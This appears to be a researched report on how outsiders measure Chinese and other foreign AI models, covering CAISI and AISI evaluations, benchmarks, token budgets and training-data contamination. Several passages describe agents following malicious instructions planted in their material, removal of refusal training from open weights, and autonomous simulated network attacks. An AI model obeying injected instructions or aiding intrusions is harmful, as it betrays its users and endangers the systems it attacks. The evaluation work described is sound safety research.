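# Measuring the Capabilities of AI Models from Chinese and Other Labs That Publish Little in English

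## Which AI labs are hard to judge from outside, and what do they make public?

Governments, companies and researchers regularly try to work out how capable foreign AI models are without access to the inside of the companies that built them. These are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and work through long tasks on a computer. Most of the attention goes to China, whose developers come closest to the American leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Outsiders have difficulty judging a model because its developer controls most of the evidence about it, choosing which test scores to publish, whether others may run the model themselves, and how much to write about its training.

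In July 2026, for example, the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba previewed a model, Qwen3.8, and declared it second in the world, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Alibaba had shown no test results and had not yet released the model for download (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*), so outsiders had little more than the company's word by which to judge the claim that week.

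People act on claims about these models' capabilities, most plainly in American export policy. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), three fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, assessed the V4 model that the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released in April 2026. Chris McGuire used an estimate that America leads by about seven months, credited US limits on chip sales with part of that lead, and concluded that tighter limits could extend it to years. Jessica Brandt used the same estimate and suggested sanctioning firms that train their models on the outputs of American ones and adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign firms under trade restrictions. Michael Horowitz agreed that American models were ahead but thought this was the wrong thing to argue about, because a cheap model that spreads quickly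 may give a country more power than the best one.

McGuire's case depends heavily on the size of the lead. If the lead were one month, the same chip limits would look like a failure, and even a reliable estimate of seven months cannot show how large the lead would have been without them. Defence planners need the estimate too. When the Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, in October 2022, it cited military uses of AI as one reason.

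Buyers make the same judgement on a smaller scale. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a model for Southeast Asian languages on top of Alibaba's Qwen, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). But a model's popularity is a poor guide for the next buyer. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, the Chinese models in the top ten handled about nine times as much text as the American ones in the last week of November 2026. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* for the business news outlet Yicai, compared this with the capability ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, where the best Chinese model came eleventh. Price explains much of the difference. OpenRouter's figures also leave out everything that customers buy directly from a developer.

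### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for instance, consists of realistic command-line tasks, each with its own strict test of the result. Developers train on text from all over the internet, so a public benchmark's tasks can end up in the training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. This is unlikely with a held-out test, which is a benchmark whose tasks nobody has published.

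Training a model adjusts a very long list of numbers called its parameters or weights. If a company publishes these numbers, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. Many people loosely call such models "open source", although the training data usually stays private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders use it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to a model on someone else's computers. With an API, a tester can send thousands of questions automatically and record every answer. A consumer app is much less useful for testing, because the user often cannot tell which version is answering or control how long it may work on a question.

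The frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given date. Writers often mean only the publicly released ones, and careful writers say which they mean, because the leading labs have stronger models that they have not released. The frontier also moves quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's tests when it came out in July 2026. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that it ranked ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

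A capability gap is the difference in ability between two models, or between the best models of two countries, on a stated set of tests. The same gap can be expressed as a lag, the number of months earlier that the leader reached the follower's present level. The choice of tests can change which model is ahead. When Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026, the company's own charts showed it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, by 75.7 to 74.2, but behind on Terminal-Bench 4.0, by 48.5 to 59.6 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

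Scores also depend on who ran the test. Alibaba's Terminal-Bench chart put Kimi K3.1 at 67.2, well ahead of the American model Opus 5.5. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, reported 65.7 for Kimi and 66.4 for Opus on the same benchmark in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Alibaba therefore gave its competitor's model a higher score than Moonshot did, and gave Opus a score almost seven points lower. These differences could arise without cheating, because such scores depend on how much text a model may produce before it must stop and on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. Moonshot also reported a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on its internal Kimi Code Bench, which outsiders cannot rerun.

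### What the main Chinese developers release

Eight Chinese companies matter most, and they differ widely in what they release. Four of them are start-ups that publish the weights of major models. DeepSeek is the best known, because its R1 model unsettled stock markets in January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that its strongest model will also be open, according to 字母榜's *张一鸣反对梁文锋* (2026), a Chinese article on the rivalry between Liang and the founder of ByteDance. Moonshot released more than the weights of Kimi K3. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), it also released key training infrastructure and a technical report, which is a developer's own paper on how it built a model and how the model scored. Moonshot released the weights of the improved K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's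 *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

The other two start-ups are Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and MiniMax of Shanghai. Because their models are open, competitors can compare their own models with them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a rival family of open-weight models, makes such a comparison with GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3. It reports that GLM-5.2 is far ahead of every other open-weight model, including the K2-Horizon models, on a benchmark of advanced scientific problems. Because this result comes from a competitor, it is stronger evidence than the same figure in a launch announcement.

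Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, also leans towards openness, according to 字母榜, which describes its path as similar to DeepSeek's. Tencent's newest model in late November was Hunyuan Hy4 flash.

Alibaba is harder to classify. From the first Qwen generation, it released open-weight models alongside a larger "Max" model that customers could only use through Alibaba's services, according to 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an analysis of the Qwen3.8 release by Tencent's technology news service. On 13 August 2026, Alibaba released the weights of a Max-size model for the first time, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. Three months later it kept Qwen4-Max closed. In early December it released the weights of a smaller Qwen4 model, covered in TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), which has 35 billion parameters,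 about a seventieth as many as Qwen3.8.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the search company Baidu offer their best models only through an app and a paid API. ByteDance's Doubao is the most important closed model line in China. At the start of December 2026, its main version was still Doubao 2.1, released in June and upgraded in September, and the next version, planned for August, had not appeared, according to 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿”*. ByteDance also has an open line, Seed-OSS, and has finished the first stage of training new Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026). Baidu opened the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025 but kept the larger Ernie 5.0, announced that November, to its own services.

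All eight labs make their main language model available outside a consumer app, so a determined tester can at least send questions to every one. The list will grow, however. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the tech industry that now build their own models.

Sber, a Russian state-controlled bank, makes GigaChat, and in November 2025 it released the weights of a preview version with about 700 billion parameters. The Russian search company Yandex makes YandexGPT. It has released the weights of a small "Lite" version and sells access to the stronger "Pro" models through its cloud service. Both companies publish mainly in Russian, and Western leaderboards seldom include their models, so outsiders know less about the models than they could learn from the available weights.

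### Where the evidence runs out

Chinese labs disclose a good deal about the models that get the most attention, and not only in Chinese. Other researchers cite Moonshot's paper *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* in English-language work such as *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), a study of training methods. DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that V4 trails the best models by roughly three to six months, which companies rarely admit about a new product. Testers can examine Kimi K3 more closely than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, whose makers release no weights.

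The reports leave out some information. McGuire pointed out that DeepSeek did not say which chips it trained V4 on, although it had done so for the previous model, V3. US officials allege that the chips were smuggled. Alibaba described how to run Qwen3.8 but, unlike Moonshot with K3, gave no systematic account of how it trained the model.

Closed commercial models are a bigger problem, and Alibaba's reversal shows how quickly it can arise. In September 2026, an analyst who judged the company by its downloadable models was seeing close to its best work. In December, the same method would measure a small Qwen4 model meant for local use.

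Even a flagship model with open weights can differ from what its developer sells or could build. The open-weight version of Qwen3.8 handles only text and always runs in its slower "thinking" mode, while Alibaba's paid cloud version also accepts images and has built-in tools. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. Tests of the released weights therefore give a fair picture of what the public can now do with Kimi, but they probably underestimate the cyberattack capabilities Moonshot could build into a model.

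Some models have not been seen by anyone outside the lab. ByteDance is training one with as many as 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3, according to a Financial Times report that 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026) relayed in August. The work was then at an early stage, and it was uncertain whether ByteDance would ever release the model. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said during a quarterly results presentation that the next Qwen model is in training on the company's own chips, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). Reports like these can show that a model is in training and roughly how big it is, but they are not evidence of how good it will be.

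Some of the most useful statements exist only in Chinese. According to the same 钛媒体 article, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff in mid-2026 that the company's language models had fallen somewhat further behind the leading foreign ones. The remark reached the public second-hand, but it deserves some weight because executives have little reason to criticize their own product to employees. In early December, Zhu Wenjia, who works on the later stages of ByteDance's model training, spoke publicly about the company's research and warned against shortcuts. 王 (2026) called this a rare case of ByteDance discussing the details of its models in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*.

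Military research institutes are the hardest of all to see into, and outsiders know them mostly through patents and tenders.

### The available methods

Each way of judging a model from outside provides different evidence. Downloading the weights and running tests on them shows what the model can do with the settings and tools the tester gave it. Testing through an API shows how a remote service answered on a given day. Chinese-language test suites measure how models do on tasks written in Chinese, and are often run by Chinese evaluators who include local models that Western testers skip. Leaderboards collect scores on shared benchmarks, or the votes of users who compared two answers side by side. A technical report contains what the developer chose to disclose about its methods, computing power and results. Patents, procurement notices and publication counts show what organisations have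 claimed, tried to buy or published, but involve no model testing. None of these directly measures the lead in months that policymakers often quote, which is usually calculated from the dates on which different models reached the same score.

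## What is learnt by downloading a model's weights and testing it oneself?

A tester who runs a downloaded model can check the developer's claims using their own questions. The developer cannot see those questions or change the model during the test. Two government bodies regularly test Chinese models and publish the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department, and its official tasks include evaluating the AI systems of US adversaries. NIST now lists it on its website as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its reports on Chinese models use the old name. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published comparisons of open-weight and closed models, but these cover only hacking ability.

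### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and loaded them onto cloud servers it controlled. It did not test the model through Z.ai's own API or other companies that host it, and warned that tests of those services might give different results. The American models in the comparison were closed, so CAISI tested them through APIs.

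Downloading a large model is free, but running it takes a lot of hardware. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8, takes up about 4.8 terabytes. One H200, an Nvidia chip that CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Testers can save memory through quantisation, which means storing the parameters at lower precision. At 8 bits, the same model takes up half the space but still needs about 17 H200s just to hold the weights. The rounding loses some information, so a tester who quantises a model to save money may measure a weaker model than the one the developer sells.

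CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. It inferred this from the model's listing on the OpenRouter marketplace. Its results therefore show roughly how the model performs for Z.ai's customers, and could slightly understate the capabilities of the 16-bit version.

CAISI then configured the model as Z.ai recommends. The settings control how much text the model can process at once, how long an answer may be, how random the choice of each word is and whether the model's earlier reasoning stays available to it. CAISI also ran the model at its highest reasoning setting. Researchers call this kind of work elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, settings, tools and budgets.

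Small details of elicitation can decide which model looks better. For mathematics tests, Z.ai supplies a prompt that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score in a fixed format. With this prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school competition problems called OTIS-AIME 2025, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 97.1%. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower, so a tester who overlooked the prompt would have reported that the model was clearly behind in mathematics.

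CAISI then checked its installation by repeating two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and the 2026 AIME (an American school mathematics competition). It reproduced Z.ai's results on both, which made a serious configuration error unlikely and suggested that the 8-bit rounding had done little harm. But both tests consist of single questions with short answers, so they could miss a fault that appears only after hours of work with tools, when the model has a very long record to keep track of.

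CAISI ran its full set of benchmarks only after this. For tasks that require many steps, such as repairing a piece of software, it used the same simple scaffold for every model. The scaffold comes with Inspect, a testing toolkit built by AISI, and has the model reason about the task, use a tool, read the result and repeat. Using one scaffold keeps the comparison even, but no model gets the tools its developer designed for it. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software faults, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. Its scores are therefore best compared with each other, not with those in a company's launch announcement.

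### Why a token limit can hide ability

Models read and write text in tokens, which on average are slightly shorter than an English word. CAISI gave each model up to 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, and up to a million on two other benchmarks. It calculates the total like this:

weighted tokens = tokens written + 0.23 × unique tokens read + 0.02 × all tokens read

The last term includes text that the model rereads. Its weight is small, but the term can grow large because a model working in steps normally rereads the whole record of its work before each new step.

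Suppose one model writes 5,000 tokens at each step and another, which reasons at greater length, writes 20,000. Counting only the tokens they write, plus 2% of those tokens each time they are reread, the first model can take 62 steps within its budget of 500,000 weighted tokens and the second can take 20. If the task needs 30 steps, the second model will fail even if all its reasoning is correct, and it will get the same score as a model that had no idea what to do.

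Longer reasoning can also save steps by preventing mistakes, so a model that writes a lot is not always at a disadvantage. But the highest thinking setting, which CAISI chose to get the best out of each model, also tends to use up the budget fastest. Without a budget limit, the cost of testing would have no ceiling, and a model that succeeds only after enormous expense would look as good as one that succeeds at once. A better solution is to test with several budgets and see whether the ranking changes, and AISI has done something close to this.

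### What CAISI found

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report contains scores on nine benchmarks. These six, in per cent, show how uneven the model is next to three American ones:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
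| ExploitBench | Developing attacks on known software flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The science and mathematics questions have become too easy to separate these models. The models all score above 90%, and the differences are mostly within the margin of error. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5. PortBench is CAISI's own held-out test, so Z.ai could not have trained its model on the tasks.

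Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out, but measured it at 42% on PortBench. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% on the same benchmark in CAISI's April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

CAISI combined its results into a single scale using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts it about six months behind. In hacking, it performed similarly to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of about four months. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released, but still behind the American frontier.

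This comparison favours the American models in one respect, because CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Companies run these filters in their service, in addition to training closed models to refuse harmful requests. CAISI left the trained refusals in place for every model, including GLM-5.2.

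Switching the filters off makes sense to find out which country's models are more capable, because a blocked answer doesn't show what a model can do. But the public uses these models with the filters on, so for someone who wants help with hacking, the American lead is smaller than the table suggests and could disappear on some tasks. In a separate test of ten ExploitBench tasks, CAISI ran every model with its developer's normal safeguards, and GLM-5.2 never refused to continue. Filters make much less difference to mathematics or ordinary programming.

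Trained refusals can also distort the results, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that fails it. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its refusal training, but CAISI did not test such altered versions, so the scores could understate what a determined user might get out of an open-weight model. For GLM-5.2, this effect is probably small on exploit development, because it refused none of those ten tasks.

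### CAISI's earlier evaluations

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

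The report also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The next year, none of the publicly available attacks of this kind that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI measures the American lead for a department that has a political interest in it, and a reader could reasonably suspect that it chooses tests that favour American models. Some of its later findings count against that suspicion. In its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reported that the model was cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, and said that it had chosen the benchmarks in advance rather than by their results.

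CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but CAISI described it as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On one hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench, Kimi scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7%, but on another, Cybench, both scored 40%, far behind GPT-5's 73.5%. In repairing software, Kimi scored 56.2%, compared with 66.7% for Opus 4, which was already half a year old. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, however, it got the highest score of all the models, 93.1%, so someone who looked only at the mathematics results would have concluded that China had caught up.

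### AISI's tests of hacking ability

AISI has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave AISI's first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The lag gives people who defend computer networks time to find and repair weaknesses with the strongest closed models, before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and remove its safeguards. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the most capable open-weight hacking model at its release.

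The first part of the study consisted of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, 19 suit those with three to ten years, and eight call for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

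GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, although eight tasks are too few to say much about expert-level work. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

AISI also tested the effect of the token limit. It ran its full set of 96 tasks with up to 50 million tokens each, twenty times as many as before, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. If the smaller limit had held back only the Chinese models, they would have moved up in this comparison, so the limit does not explain the gap on short hacking tasks.

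The second part used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to carry out a 32-step attack on its own. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs with up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded the average number of steps it completed.

GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier in hacking even then.

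AISI concluded that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. This range fits GLM-5.2 but is low for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose lag on the simulated network must have been at least seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

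The token limit is another possible reason, and it is harder to rule out here. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI noticed that performance on its simulated networks was still improving when runs reached 100 million tokens. That article covers Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the limit seems to hold back strong American models too. These runs don't show whether a higher limit would narrow or widen the gap.

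Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out large differences in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. On short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These prices are only a guide, since AISI did not run the Chinese models through their developers' own services. Many cheap attempts can make up for a weaker model where success depends partly on luck, but not where the model cannot do a step at all.

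In 2025, AISI had measured a wider gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September. It used the same 70 tasks both times, which makes the narrowing more believable. But the two ranges overlap, the newer one is based on two models, and AISI has not published the 2025 results in the same detail.

AISI's result probably also errs in the opposite direction. AISI did no special work to get the best out of the open-weight models and said it had probably underestimated them slightly, so the true gap may be a little shorter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resembles Opus 4.6 in hacking, which supports AISI's result on short tasks. But the two bodies work together and CAISI runs its tests with AISI's software, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

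### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that its four-to-seven-month estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. An early look at Moonshot's Kimi K3 that month suggested that open-weight models had not yet done so, but the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed only a small selection of tests (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

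Moonshot's next model came much closer. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with far more of the later training that teaches a model to carry out tasks. On 8 December 2026, AISI reported that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach this level. Anthropic had a more capable model by December, but AISI used Mythos 5 to represent the most capable closed models as of June.

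A news report by Faisal (2026), *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details. The first network imitates a small company that follows basic security guidance, and attacking it from the inside takes 23 steps. Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version that starts outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did, although their average progress was similar. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens, twice the earlier limit, and a successful Kimi run cost about $42.

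The samples are too small to rank the two models, since three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results do show that Kimi can sometimes complete such an attack on its own, which matters more to defenders. It would probably do worse against a company that was watching, because the test networks had no security staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms.

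The two models were tested under different conditions, as is usual. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, while AISI tested Kimi as released and found that it refused none of the tasks. AISI used Kimi through an API rather than testing a downloaded copy. Moonshot published the weights in November, so other testers can check whether their own copies perform equally well.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, within the range that AISI had estimated in July, but the best closed models had improved in the meantime. Kimi and Mythos 5 each failed in all 12 attempts to break into AISI's hardest network, which has no deliberately planted weakness. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had already beaten that network. AISI expects open-weight models to reach the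 level of today's best closed models during 2027.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that it curbed the model's hacking skills. In AISI's tests, the model, which anyone can now download, still attacked a small company's simulated network about as well as the best closed model of June. Moonshot's claim may well be true. AISI did not test the development of new exploits, where a reduction might show most clearly, and a version without the curbs might have done better on the simulated networks too.

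## Do public test scores overstate what Chinese models can do?

DeepSeek and CAISI both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, but DeepSeek's results matched it to models about six months newer than CAISI's did. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI ran its own suite in April and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

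DeepSeek's written claims about V4 were more modest than its scores. As Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out, the report compared V4's reasoning and agent work with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were roughly half a year old. DeepSeek put V4's lag at three to six months, so it disagreed with CAISI less than a comparison of their scores would suggest.

### Where V4 Pro fell behind

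CAISI used nine benchmarks. The scores are in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Stanford mathematics tournament | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Princeton mathematics competition | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
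| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another programming language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |

V4 Pro is never more than seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the first six tests, but it is 33 to 39 points behind on the last three. PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 are held-out tests, although a limited number of third parties may have seen the ARC tasks. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the puzzles.

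V4 Pro's profile alone is no evidence that DeepSeek trained on the tests. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same profile, doing well on public mathematics and science and poorly on PortBench and hacking. V4 Pro also did poorly on a test it could have seen. CAISI took the 285 hacking puzzles from a public teaching platform at Arizona State University, so DeepSeek could have trained on them, but V4 Pro still scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5.

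As with GLM-5.2, the mathematics tests are easy, which hides part of the gap. V4 Pro's 96% on the Stanford tournament looks close to GPT-5.5's 99%, but it means four times as many wrong answers. That doesn't explain the results against Opus 4.6, however. V4 Pro beat Opus on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the last three benchmarks.

### Choosing the benchmarks

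A developer can make its model look better than it is by reporting only the tests on which the model does well, even if every published number is true. An outsider can detect this by repeating some of the published tests. If the scores hold up, the developer ran its tests honestly and any disagreement comes from which tests each side used. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result, then found that V4 Pro did worse on several tests that DeepSeek's report did not include. DeepSeek could not have included PortBench, which only CAISI can run, so its absence is not evidence of DeepSeek's motives.

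CAISI chose its tests too, and sceptics saw an American agency announcing that American models do best on tests that only it can run. CAISI replied that it had fixed the suite in advance. That means it could not have dropped a test after seeing the scores, but it could still have chosen the kinds of task at which American models are strong. CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek had already described five of the nine tests, but not the three with the largest gaps. CAISI has since used PortBench and its hacking puzzles again, on GLM-5.2.

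The size of the lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI weights five fields equally and splits each field's weight equally among its tests. Under this rule, the three tests in the table with large gaps get half of the total weight, because ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only test of hacking. Someone who cares mostly about science and mathematics would reasonably conclude that the lag is much smaller.

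The secrecy objection applies fully to PortBench but only partly to ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, not the government. The tasks were also better hidden from V4 Pro's developer than from the American developers, because CAISI ran its own copy of V4 Pro on cloud servers but had to send the tasks to the developers of the closed American models. Any leak this way would therefore have been to an American company, though CAISI regards both tests as uncontaminated.

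The start-up Datacurve has provided some independent support. In mid-2026 it released DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose tasks it wrote itself instead of taking them from the public history of software projects. On the launch leaderboard, *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 54%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 solved 24% and V4 Pro solved 8%. This gap is even wider than the one CAISI measured. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 10%, so the new tasks did not simply separate American models from Chinese ones. According to VentureBeat, the leading American developers' models were within 30 points of each other on an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, while scores on DeepSWE spanned 70 points.

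The other complaint is that CAISI based its finding that V4 Pro was cheap for its ability on a comparison with just one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI had excluded every American model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only that one. Across seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini. Relying on a single model makes the finding fragile, although it favoured the Chinese model.

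### Contamination

*CoEval* (2026) isolates the effect of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. The researchers made a very small Qwen model memorise 200 published science questions. It then scored 100% on those questions, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions of the same kind, the Qwen model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

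*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a larger test, which mixed three full copies of six benchmarks into a Qwen model's training examples. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after a similar amount of clean training. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%. Contamination therefore raised the average by 10.8 points, more than half the 18.7-point gain from the much larger clean training set.

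Contamination can be unintentional, because the people who compile large web collections rarely manage to remove every copy of a popular test. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, in one public collection of training text. A lab in any country that trains on such text also trains on the questions.

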